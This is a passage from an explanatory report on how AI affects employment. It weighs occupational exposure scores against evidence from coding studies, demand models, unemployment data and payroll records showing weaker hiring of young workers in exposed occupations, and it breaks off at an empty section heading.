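Reorganisation can also remove tasks that no machine ever performs, as happened to the typewriter mechanics in the ILO brief. A bookkeeping clerk who matches order forms with invoices could lose that task if buyer and seller moved to a shared system that creates each invoice from the order, because the two would always agree. The task would disappear even if a rater had been right to give it a low score for AI. An occupation can also survive the loss of the tasks that defined it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note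 that bank tellers moved from handling cash to serving customers.

Software development is the best-documented case of a large saving on one task producing a much smaller change in the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may use it privately.

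The researchers followed three generations of tools: software that suggests the next lines of code, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. With all three, the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 180%. The gains shrank at each later stage of production:

| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output before |
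|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage, a standard formula with that elasticity is:

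$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

$X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is the human effort to review and release it, and $Y$ is finished software, all starting at 1. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, and the researchers' full model has several stages. If $X$ rises to 2.8 and $H$ stays at 1, $Y$ rises by 24%. Doubling $X$ from there adds only about two percentage points, and no amount of code can raise $Y$ by more than 26%.

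The GitHub study covers mostly public projects and has only indirect evidence about quality. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern within firms, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. It compared firms that adopted coding tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. Agents raised the number of lines of code by 30%, much less than in the GitHub study, partly because the average for a firm includes employees who didn't use them. The amount of completed work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent more code back for changes. The firms' total employment did not change significantly either.

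The constraint both studies describe could loosen. If AI begins to write code that needs less review, or takes over the reviewing, output could rise much faster with the same staff. Even now, the constraint doesn't necessarily protect jobs. A developer who produces 30% more releases in the same hours uses about 23% less labour for each one. Whether the industry then needs fewer developers depends on how much more software people want.

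### What happens to demand

The ILO brief notes that automation can create jobs by lowering costs and expanding sales. The number of jobs created depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%.

Suppose AI removes 30% of the labour needed for each unit of a service, labour is the only cost, and the price falls by the same 30%. Employment is the labour per unit multiplied by the number of units sold. With an elasticity of ε (epsilon), sales rise to $0.7^{-\varepsilon}$ times their old level, so:

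$$\frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{old}}} = 0.7 \times 0.7^{-\varepsilon} = 0.7^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | None |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |

The AI, the task and the labour saved are the same in every row. Bookkeeping is probably closer to the first row, since a firm that has to close its books once a month will not close them more often because it has become cheaper.

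The example assumes that AI costs nothing, that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers, that wages and hours per worker stay the same, that the elasticity is constant, and that nothing else in the economy changes. Some of these assumptions make the result look too favourable. If labour is half of the cost and the other half stays fixed, a 30% saving on labour lowers the price by 15%. Employment then falls by 24%, 18% and 11% at the three elasticities, so the industry that would have grown by a fifth shrinks instead. It would need an elasticity of about 2.2 to keep all its jobs. If firms keep the whole saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and employment drops by the full 30%.

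Other changes can preserve or create jobs. Wages may fall as people compete for the remaining work, which gives employers less reason to replace them, though those who keep their jobs earn less. Customers who save money on one service can spend it on another. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give health care as an example of something people buy more of as their incomes rise, so jobs lost in other industries may reappear there. AI may also create new tasks. But the standard models compare the economy before and after the change and assume that workers move straight into new jobs, so they leave out the two years a bookkeeper might need to retrain as a nurse.

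There is little evidence so far that cheaper software leads people to use more of it. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. This isn't a clean test of how demand responds to price, because many apps were already free and the data leave out software that firms buy or build for themselves.

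Studies of individual firms can also miss how demand shifts between firms. A firm that adopts AI early may cut its prices, win customers from its rivals and hire more people, while the rivals lay off more people than it hires. Employment can therefore hold steady at firms that use AI while falling across the industry.

### How job losses spread to other occupations

The network of occupations in the ILO brief links jobs that involve similar work activities, which gives a rough guide to where people might go if they lost their jobs. Suppose 1,000 accountants lose their jobs and 400 of them apply for work in compliance, a field that normally has 600 applicants for 500 openings a year. With 1,000 applicants for those openings, the average chance of getting one falls from 83% to 50%. This could happen even if AI couldn't do any compliance tasks, and the exposure score for compliance work would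 not change.

In general, if $D_k$ people lose jobs in occupation $k$ and a share $m_{kj}$ of them look for work in occupation $j$, the number of extra applicants there is:

$$A_j = \sum_k m_{kj}\,D_k$$

Exposure scores don't measure the number or share of people displaced. Displacement can also have further effects after workers first change occupations. Extra applicants may push down pay in compliance, for example, which sends some people on to a third occupation and changes how the cost of a worker compares with the cost of AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe models that follow these rounds of adjustment.

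AI can increase competition for jobs even if nobody loses one. If it lets less experienced people do work that once required an expert, more people can apply for that work and pay may fall, even as employment grows. If AI takes over only the simpler parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay may rise.

According to the brief, manual, care and craft jobs are partly insulated because they have few links to the most exposed occupations. That seems right for jobs that need long training, such as skilled crafts, but it is less convincing for jobs that people can start with little preparation. An office clerk who can't find another office job may apply to be a driver or a care assistant even though the work is different, and a network based on similar activities would largely fail to capture that move. Links between occupations also help people who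 lose their jobs, because an accountant with several related fields to try has a better chance of finding work than someone whose skills fit only one.

### Whether the losses must be small

These steps support the brief's conclusion that exposure scores are not enough to forecast job losses, but they don't show that the losses will be small. The same exposure score is compatible with very different changes in employment. For example, if AI could halve the time for 60% of the work in an occupation, full use would cut labour per unit of output by 30%. Under the other assumptions of the demand example, if AI reaches a quarter of the industry's output, employment falls by about 4% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by about 4% at 1.5. If it reaches 90%, employment falls by about 15% at the lower elasticity and rises by about 17% at the higher one.

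The brief discusses the forces that protect jobs more than those that threaten them. Its key points include the historical contribution of productivity gains to net job growth, while the typewriter mechanics appear only in a footnote. The main exception is competition from displaced workers, which the brief discusses at some length as a danger that the scores miss. The brief's list of the scores' limits does not show that jobs are safe.

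Executives make hiring decisions, and those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would cut employment at their own firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, while employees predicted a rise of 0.5%. Both figures are small, but an average across all firms could include much larger cuts in a few occupations.

In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) argue that agents will remove much of the protection that jobs get from the way their tasks fit together. Earlier measures assumed that AI would take over individual tasks while a person coordinated the rest, but an agent can also do the coordinating. They imagine a bookkeeping agent that closes the monthly accounts at 80% of a person's quality, with one human reviewer correcting the errors of fifty such agents. A firm using these agents would have good reason to cut the bookkeeper's job and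 keep a small team for exceptions. The argument depends on checking being quick, and Chen and Stratton found that agents made reviewing slower. Chen and Stratton's evidence comes from software firms up to March 2026, so their finding may not hold for accounting or later systems.

### A model that adds adoption to exposure

Gupta and Kumar turn their argument into projections for 236 occupations in five US metropolitan areas from 2025 to 2030. Since they assume that adoption is the same for all tasks in a given place and year, their score for an occupation amounts to:

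$$\text{ATE} = V \sum_t w_t \, \text{CAP}_t \, \text{COV}_t \qquad\qquad V = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(\tau - \tau_0)}}$$

ATE stands for "agentic task exposure". For each task $t$, $w_t$ is its importance in the occupation, $\text{CAP}_t$ is how well AI can do it, and $\text{COV}_t$ is how much of it an agent could complete without handing over to a person. $V$ is adoption, which follows an S-shaped curve over time. The curve has ceiling $L$ and steepness $k$, $\tau$ is the year, and $\tau_0$ is the date of fastest growth. Gupta and Kumar call a score of 0.35 or more a moderate risk of displacement and 0.65 or more a high risk. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 93.2% of the occupations reach moderate risk by 2030, and none reaches high risk.

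The formula does not include wages, prices or demand, so it estimates how much of an occupation's work agents might be doing, not how many jobs will disappear. It also leaves out legal barriers. Judges and credit analysts share the highest score, although Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the constitution protects many judges from replacement.

The coverage term depends on a list of keywords. For instance, a task loses 25% of its coverage if its description contains a word such as "negotiate". None of the 11 task descriptions for credit analysts contains a listed word, even though one of the tasks is contacting customers to collect overdue payments. With a broader set of phrases, four of the 11 tasks would lose coverage. Gupta and Kumar therefore call their scores upper-bound estimates.

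The number of occupations that reach moderate risk is very sensitive to $k$, which sets how fast adoption grows. In the main version, $k$ is 0.85 for San Francisco, and 70.8% of occupations there reach moderate risk in 2027. The share is 2.5% when $k$ is 0.40 and 87.3% when it is 1.20. Adoption changes much less, from 69% at the lowest $k$ to 84% in the main version and 89% at the highest. But so many occupations score close to the 0.35 threshold that a modest change in adoption moves most of them across it. Headcounts of exposed workers are sensitive in the same way.

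Even the slowest of these cases may be too fast. When Gupta and Kumar fitted the curve to data on job adverts, they got a $k$ of about 0.14, roughly a sixth of the value they chose and well below the 0.40 in their cautious case. If $k$ is 0.14 and nothing else in the formula changes, adoption in San Francisco reaches 64% in 2030 and the highest-scoring occupations reach about 0.33, so no occupation would be at moderate risk.

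The 2026 surveys also suggest that the main version overestimates the speed of AI adoption. Its curve for New York, the slowest of the five areas, reaches about 48% in October 2026. In the Census data for that month, 40.7% of the largest US firms reported using any kind of AI in any part of the business.

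## Employment across all workers in exposed occupations

Nobody can fully check Gupta and Kumar's projections until 2030, but researchers have already compared older exposure scores with later changes in employment. High scores have generally not predicted job losses across the workforce, but many of these comparisons could only have detected large losses. The newest American data also indicate that unemployed people from exposed occupations are taking longer to find work, a problem that counts of jobs and layoffs can miss.

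### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The best-known figure from any exposure measure is Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, meaning they were in occupations with an estimated probability of automation above 70%. Frey and Osborne used employment data for 2010. Slides from Technequality, a European research project, quote their timeframe as "perhaps a decade or two", which means 2020 or 2030.

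Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate the number of jobs that will actually be automated". Their 47% figure therefore measured exposure, as the ILO brief uses the term. Many people read it as a forecast, and later researchers have tested it and similar claims as if they were forecasts.

In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a study by Michael Handel, a sociologist on its staff. Handel examined occupations that well-known writing on automation had named as especially vulnerable, comparing their growth in 1999–2009 and 2008–18 with the bureau's projections for 2019–29. If AI and advanced robots were displacing workers faster than earlier technology had, these occupations should have started to shrink faster in the second decade. Handel found little support for a general acceleration of job losses. According to *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, a news summary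 of the study, Handel identified 11 at-risk occupations, and employment rose in many occupations that automation might threaten.

An occupation can grow even if automation eliminated some of its jobs. As Handel points out, a growing population usually raises the demand for labour, so an occupation can grow by 5% when it would have grown by 12% without the new technology. Comparing each occupation with its own past partly addresses this problem. The study is also limited to the examples that writers chose, rather than all 702 occupations that Frey and Osborne scored.

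Some estimates of jobs at risk counted too many workers. Handel notes that estimates for self-driving trucks sometimes used a category of three million drivers, although only 1.7 million of them drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers and other vehicles that rarely make long motorway journeys.

A more recent study gives more support to Frey and Osborne's scores. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared the scores with US employment from 2019 to 2024. Occupations with high or moderate risk scores had worse employment outcomes than low-risk ones. They made the same comparison with the Microsoft scores, which are based on Copilot conversations, and found that high-scoring occupations gained jobs overall and their wages rose.

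The 2017 ranking therefore got the direction right over those five years, but it's hard to attribute the high-risk group's weaker growth to automation. Frey and Osborne gave high scores to many low-paid service jobs, and the pandemic, which fell in the middle of the period, hit those jobs hard. Weaker growth is also a much smaller effect than the loss of nearly half of all jobs. Broady and her co-authors conclude that exposure scores indicate restructuring better than they forecast decline, which is close to the ILO's position.

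### Combining several scores

The strongest evidence that exposure scores can predict trouble comes from Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*. They obtained monthly counts of people receiving unemployment benefits from every US state for 2010 to 2020, broken down by the person's last occupation. From these they calculated an "unemployment risk" for each occupational group, state and month:

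$$p = \frac{U}{U + E}$$

$U$ is the number of benefit recipients whose last job was in the group, and $E$ is the number of people working in it. A group with 2,000 recipients and 98,000 workers has a risk of 2%.

Frank and his co-authors then tested how well exposure scores account for differences in this risk (strictly, in its logarithm). They measured the fit with a statistic called R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

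Here $y$ is the actual value, $\hat{y}$ is the value predicted from the scores, and $\bar{y}$ is the overall average. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than using the average every time, and an R² of 1 means they match the actual values exactly.

| What the model uses | Variation in unemployment risk explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's scores | 0.1% |
| Share of workers with a bachelor's degree | 1.8% |
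| The best single score (Arntz and colleagues, 2016) | 10.7% |
| Twelve scores combined | 29.8% |
| Education, skills, state, year and month, without the twelve scores | 57.4% |
| The same, with the twelve scores | 75.5% |

"Explains 30%" means that the model's squared prediction errors are 30% smaller than they would be from guessing the average, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller. With the best single score, the typical error is about 5% smaller. The 30% figure doesn't mean that AI caused 30% of unemployment or that the model is right 30% of the time.

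The result is also a fit to past data, not a forecast. To check for overfitting, Frank and his co-authors split the records into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and predicted the tenth, and the combined scores still improved the predictions. But the held-out records came from the same decade as the rest, often from the same occupation and state within a month or two. A forecast would have used the data up to 2015, say, to predict 2016 to 2020, with only the scores that existed at the time. This model uses ratings of language models from 2023 to help account for unemployment in 2010.

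The individual coefficients make it harder to conclude from this result that AI causes job loss. In the combined model, occupations with higher exposure to language models had lower unemployment risk, other scores being equal. With the full set of controls, the same was true of Frey and Osborne's scores, while Webb's robot score and a measure of computer use were associated with higher risk. The model predicts well by weighting some kinds of exposure positively and others negatively.

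The breadth of the occupational groups is another reason for caution. The American classification has only 22 major groups outside the armed forces, and the exposure scores don't change over the decade, so twelve fixed scores can largely distinguish the groups from one another. Construction workers, for example, often claim benefits between projects, so any mix of scores that singles out construction will help predict unemployment, even if automation plays no part. The controls for skills and education remove some of this effect. Frank and his co-authors interpret the remaining 18 points as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but accept that their study can't establish cause.

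In the study, several scores together carried more information than any single score, which fits the ILO's warning against using a score on its own. The study also supports the point that a count of jobs can hide job losses, since new people can join an occupation while others lose their jobs in it. In Nebraska, computing and mathematical occupations' share of employment rose over the decade, as did the unemployment risk in those occupations.

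### National studies since ChatGPT

Most studies of the period since November 2022 have found no clear effect on employment across all ages. Such a result is stronger evidence when the study could have detected a small effect. If AI has cut employment in an occupation by 1%, a study with a margin of error of 3% will usually find no significant effect. If a study with a margin of 0.3% finds no significant effect, it has practically ruled out a 1% loss.

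For *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab, working with the Brookings Institution, tracked the whole US workforce over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They reasoned in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. They found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was in wide use. According to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed largely steady, and unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs.

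A month earlier, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had been less sure, writing that the US "may be witnessing the early stages of AI-driven job displacement" (reported in CFO Brew, 2025). The Budget Lab has since kept updating its analysis without changing its conclusion. Its update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

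This kind of tracking would detect a collapse in office work but could miss smaller but still substantial losses. It relies on the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. If such a survey reaches 50,000 workers and 20% of them are in highly exposed jobs, the margin of sampling error on that share is about 0.35 percentage points either way, or about 560,000 people in a workforce of 160 million. Averaging several months narrows the margin, though the way the survey selects households widens it. If one in ten bookkeeping clerks lost their jobs, the 150,000 losses would be too few to show up clearly in a single month's figures.

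#### Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard could detect much smaller effects in Denmark because they linked surveys to government records. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations on whether they used AI chatbots, then followed their earnings and hours in the records. Workers who took up chatbots fared almost the same as those who didn't, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. In their review, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrast this result with evidence of weaker hiring of novices in the United States.

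The 1% limit makes this null result much more informative than most, but it applies to a narrow question. Comparing users with non-users in the same occupation can't reveal a change that affects both groups, such as an employer's decision to stop recruiting. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were common at work. Humlum and Vestergaard first called their paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The March 2026 revision is titled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, which suggests more movement beneath the stable averages.

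#### Observed usage

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, the Anthropic economists who developed the company's measure of observed exposure, used it to study US unemployment. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with workers in occupations where they had recorded no significant use of Claude. Unemployment in the exposed group had not risen systematically relative to the unexposed group since late 2022. They estimated that their method could detect a relative increase of about one percentage point. A quarter of the US workforce is around 40 million people, so roughly 400,000 extra unemployed people could have gone undetected.

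Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo also used data on Claude usage in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no detectable effect on employment. They did find that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023, and they suggest that firms are taking the gains from AI through smaller pay increases instead of job cuts.

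That is possible, and job counts could not measure that harm. But the estimated effect was largest for service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and absent for top earners, which is odd for a technology used mainly for desk work. Wages at the bottom had risen unusually fast during the staff shortages after the pandemic, so a return to normal could produce the same pattern.

The null results have exceptions. Lund and colleagues cite work by Dominski and Lee that links higher exposure to falling employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), found losses among the youngest workers, while experienced workers' employment held steady. Jed Kolko of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who reviewed the research at a Hamilton Project event, judged it inconclusive so far and a weak guide to the future.

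### A European test with the ILO's own scores

In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (October 2026), Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues tested the ILO's 2025 index against employment in 27 European countries. They averaged the ILO's scores into nine broad occupational groups, such as clerical workers and professionals, and combined them with an index of AI hiring that the OECD publishes from LinkedIn data. They found that employment grew fastest in the most exposed occupations, which seems to conflict with another finding, a negative relationship between exposure, AI hiring and employment growth.

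The negative result comes from this equation:

$$\Delta \log E_{iot} = \theta\, R_{it} X_o + \alpha_{it} + \mu_{io} + \lambda_{ot} + \varepsilon_{iot}$$

The left side is employment growth in country $i$, occupation $o$ and year $t$. $R_{it}$ is the AI hiring index for that country and year, and $X_o$ is the occupation's exposure. The next three terms account for anything that affects a whole country in one year ($\alpha$), an occupation's usual growth in one country ($\mu$), and anything that affects an occupation across Europe in one year ($\lambda$). The last term is whatever remains. The coefficient θ (theta) measures whether employment in exposed occupations grows more slowly than usual, relative to other occupations, when a country's AI hiring index is high.

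An invented example shows how both findings can be true:

| Employment growth | Year with a low AI hiring index | Year with a high AI hiring index |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical work (high exposure) | 3% | 2% |
| Labouring (low exposure) | 1% | 1% |

Clerical employment grows faster in both years, but its lead shrinks from two points to one when the index is high, so θ is negative. Clerical work's faster growth overall does not affect θ, because $\mu$ removes each occupation's usual growth.

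With the ILO's scores, θ was −0.62. This means that when the index was one standard deviation higher, an occupational group one standard deviation more exposed than another grew about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly, relative to the usual difference in their growth. The result was not statistically significant (the p-value was 0.09 by one method and 0.20 by another, both above the usual 0.05 threshold). It also depended on a few extreme values. When Bertamini and colleagues removed 14 of the 1,458 observations, most of them from a year when the survey's design changed, the estimate shrank by almost half.

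Even a significant result would not have shown that AI was replacing workers, because the OECD's index is the growth of AI-related hiring minus the growth of all hiring. If AI hiring stays flat and total hiring drops by 10%, the index rises by about 10 points. If a general hiring slowdown affects desk jobs more than manual jobs, θ would be negative even if AI had no effect. The OECD doesn't publish the two hiring counts separately, so researchers can't tell whether a negative θ reflects AI or a general slowdown.

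Exposed occupations were already growing fastest in 2017–20, before generative AI was in use, so their faster growth in the later period isn't evidence that AI is harmless, either. The earlier growth was probably due to European economies moving towards professional and technical work. Between the two periods, growth picked up most in the least exposed third of occupations. A separate before-and-after test found that growth after 2022 was about 0.4 points a year lower for each standard deviation of exposure, but this result was again not statistically significant.

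That last estimate is the closest the paper comes to a direct test of whether the ILO's scores predicted weaker employment, but it is too imprecise to settle the question. Bertamini and colleagues give a formula for the smallest effect a study has an 80% chance of detecting, which they apply to a comparison of whole countries. Applied to the before-and-after test, the formula gives about 0.9 points a year, more than twice the estimate. For the test with the hiring index, it gives between 1.0 and 1.4 points, depending on how much weight falls on a few countries. Neither test could reliably have detected a loss of half a point a year, which would add up to a serious decline within a decade.

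The nine groups are also too broad to test the ILO's most specific claims. Typists, for example, share a group with clerical workers whose exposure is much lower, so growth in other clerical jobs could hide a fall in typing jobs.

### Slower hiring in 2026

Unemployment can rise in an occupation without any increase in layoffs. If a share $s$ of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and a share $f$ of the unemployed find work, the unemployment rate settles at roughly:

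$$u = \frac{s}{s + f}$$

If 1% of workers leave their jobs each month and 25% of unemployed people find work, the unemployment rate is 3.8%. If only 20% find work, the rate rises to 4.8%, even though employers are dismissing no more people than before.

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published on 9 November 2026, Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that US unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among young workers. Kaymak attributes the difference to slower job finding. People in exposed occupations have not been leaving or losing their jobs at a faster rate.

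Kaymak's result is the clearest sign so far that exposure scores identified occupations where unemployment would rise more. It is in tension with the Budget Lab's October finding of no link with unemployment. One likely reason is that Kaymak sorts occupations by what AI is capable of, while the Budget Lab's October analysis sorts them by how much people use it.

In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Katarína Borovičková and Claudia Macaluso of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond call AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor" in the slowdown in hiring. They found that job finding fell most among people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations, but that group is too small to explain the national trend. They attribute about half of the overall decline since mid-2023 to less exposed workers.

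*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment benefit claims from exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. In September, the three-month average of new claims from highly exposed occupations fell by about 4%, to 49,900. Someone has to lose a job to make a claim, so these records can show a rise in layoffs but not a shortage of openings. Steady claims and slower job finding are consistent with employers leaving vacancies unfilled.

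The statewide total also hides increases in some groups. Claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and were still elevated in May 2026, and claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area rose sharply. The technology industry, which is concentrated there, was also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, so the timing alone can't separate the effect of AI from that of those cutbacks.

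The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a research group, and RAISE US, an organisation that former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report puts white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below its 2005 to 2019 growth trend. The size of that gap depends on the assumption that the trend would have continued. White-collar employment has actually fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million.

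The two groups say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The timing supports this, because white-collar employment began to fall five months after ChatGPT's release, when few American firms were using AI. AI is therefore very unlikely to have started the decline, though it may have deepened it since then.

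## Employment of young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest challenge to the ILO brief's warning that exposure scores do not forecast job losses is employment data on young American workers. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen in occupations with high exposure scores and grown in the others. The 2023 scores would have predicted fairly well where young people would find it harder to get work. But other things were changing in the same occupations at about the same time, especially the amount of remote work, and economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

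### The Stanford payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 million to 5 million employees in any month. They rank occupations by the exposure ratings GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues, then divide the ranked occupations into five groups.

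In the August 2026 revision, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups was about 11% lower than in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. In the other three groups it was about 10% higher. If young people's employment in exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, it would have reached 110% of its starting level, but it stood at 89%. The shortfall is therefore:

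$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

Almost half of this 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed work, so it is not a count of lost jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The same measure gave 15% on data up to July 2025, so the gap widened by four points in eleven months, to 19%. Comparing the 19% with the headline figures in earlier versions of the study, 13% and then 16%, exaggerates the change. Those earlier figures came from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm, so a general hiring freeze would not count as an effect of exposure. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, explain that after they improved their data, the adjusted estimates still had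 the same direction but depended more on choices of method. The unadjusted 19% is easier to check, but it includes the effect of everything else that differs between exposed and less exposed occupations.

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and much less from young people leaving or losing their jobs. Employment in a narrow age group can fall a long way without any dismissals, because everyone leaves the group at 26. Suppose a firm has 40 bookkeeping clerks aged 22 to 25, ten of each age. Every year ten of them turn 26 and the firm hires ten 22-year-olds. If the firm starts hiring nine a year instead, the group shrinks to 39 after one year, 38 after two and 36 after four, a 10% fall with no job losses. The number of older clerks doesn't change during those four years.

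ADP and Stanford now publish monthly updates. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with a fall. In June the fall had been 4.3%, and Richardson also reported a 2.6% fall among 26- to 30-year-olds in such jobs. Some of the fall in the older group may come from earlier, smaller intakes of young workers reaching that age. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab last updated the figures on 21 October and describes the decline in exposed early-career jobs as deepening.

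#### Reasons to suspect AI, and reasons for caution

Two patterns in the payroll data point towards AI as a cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant. Young people have also lost ground in work that relies on codified knowledge, such as that in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained jobs in occupations that depend on what people learn through practice. One would expect both patterns if employers were using language models for work they used to give to beginners. The first pattern is less clear in the monthly figures, where young workers' employment is lower in occupations with a larger share of automated use but has no clear relationship with the share of use that assists people.

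Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive facts and don't claim that AI caused the gap. They note that employment trends in more and less exposed occupations already differed somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The sample also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they included those firms.

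The gap also shrinks when the researchers adjust for the level of education in each occupation, but payroll records can't show which of two explanations is right. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, and exposure scores may reflect this because exposed occupations employ many graduates. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people acquire through formal education, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

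According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a February 2026 update to the study found that with the fullest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024. The lab thinks factors other than AI probably drove the earlier declines. The 19% figure includes those earlier declines because it is measured from November 2022.

### Fewer young workers in the same number of jobs

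Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found a similar split between age groups in the Current Population Survey. Their result is a useful check on the payroll study because the survey represents the whole country, not just one company's clients.

They rated each occupation's tasks against four stages of technology: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and agents. Three language models from different companies did the rating. Average exposure rose from about 12 points out of 100 at the first stage to 45 at the last. For computer programmers the rise was 65 points, and for dishwashers it was 9. The researchers then asked whether employment had changed differently where exposure rose more, comparing the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. In simplified form,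 their equation is:

$$\Delta Y_o = \beta\,\Delta E_o + \gamma X_o + \varepsilon_o$$

$\Delta Y_o$ is the change in employment in occupation $o$, and $\Delta E_o$ is the rise in its exposure. $X_o$ describes the occupation's workforce at the start, including age and education, so that the comparison is between occupations with similar workers. The last term is the part of the employment change that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β is the difference in employment growth associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in exposure. One standard deviation is about 12 points, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computing job.

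For workers of all ages, β was about −1.9%, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Dominski and colleagues therefore report no significant change in total employment, though the estimate is also compatible with a substantial decline of nearly 5%.

The result for workers under 30 was much clearer. Their employment fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in exposure. The fall was concentrated in office and administrative jobs, especially customer service, and among young people without a degree. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the exposed occupations, which helps explain why total employment held up. Average hourly pay in these occupations rose by about 2%, but only because the workforce had become older and better educated.

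Unemployment did not rise among young people who had already worked in these occupations, so Dominski and colleagues infer that fewer young people were entering them. The survey can't measure this directly, because it classifies unemployed people by their last job. A school-leaver who applies for call-centre work and never gets any is not counted as an unemployed call-centre worker.

The survey and the payroll data differ in part on which occupations account for the decline. In the payroll data, software developers and customer service staff aged 22 to 25 have had some of the clearest losses. Dominski and colleagues found the decline mostly in clerical work, even though AI's abilities had advanced more in technical occupations. If exposure alone determined the size of the losses, young programmers should have fared worse than young customer service staff. Much of the public debate also focuses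 on graduates, which may be a mistake if most of the young workers missing from exposed occupations never went to college.

#### What changed from the earlier version

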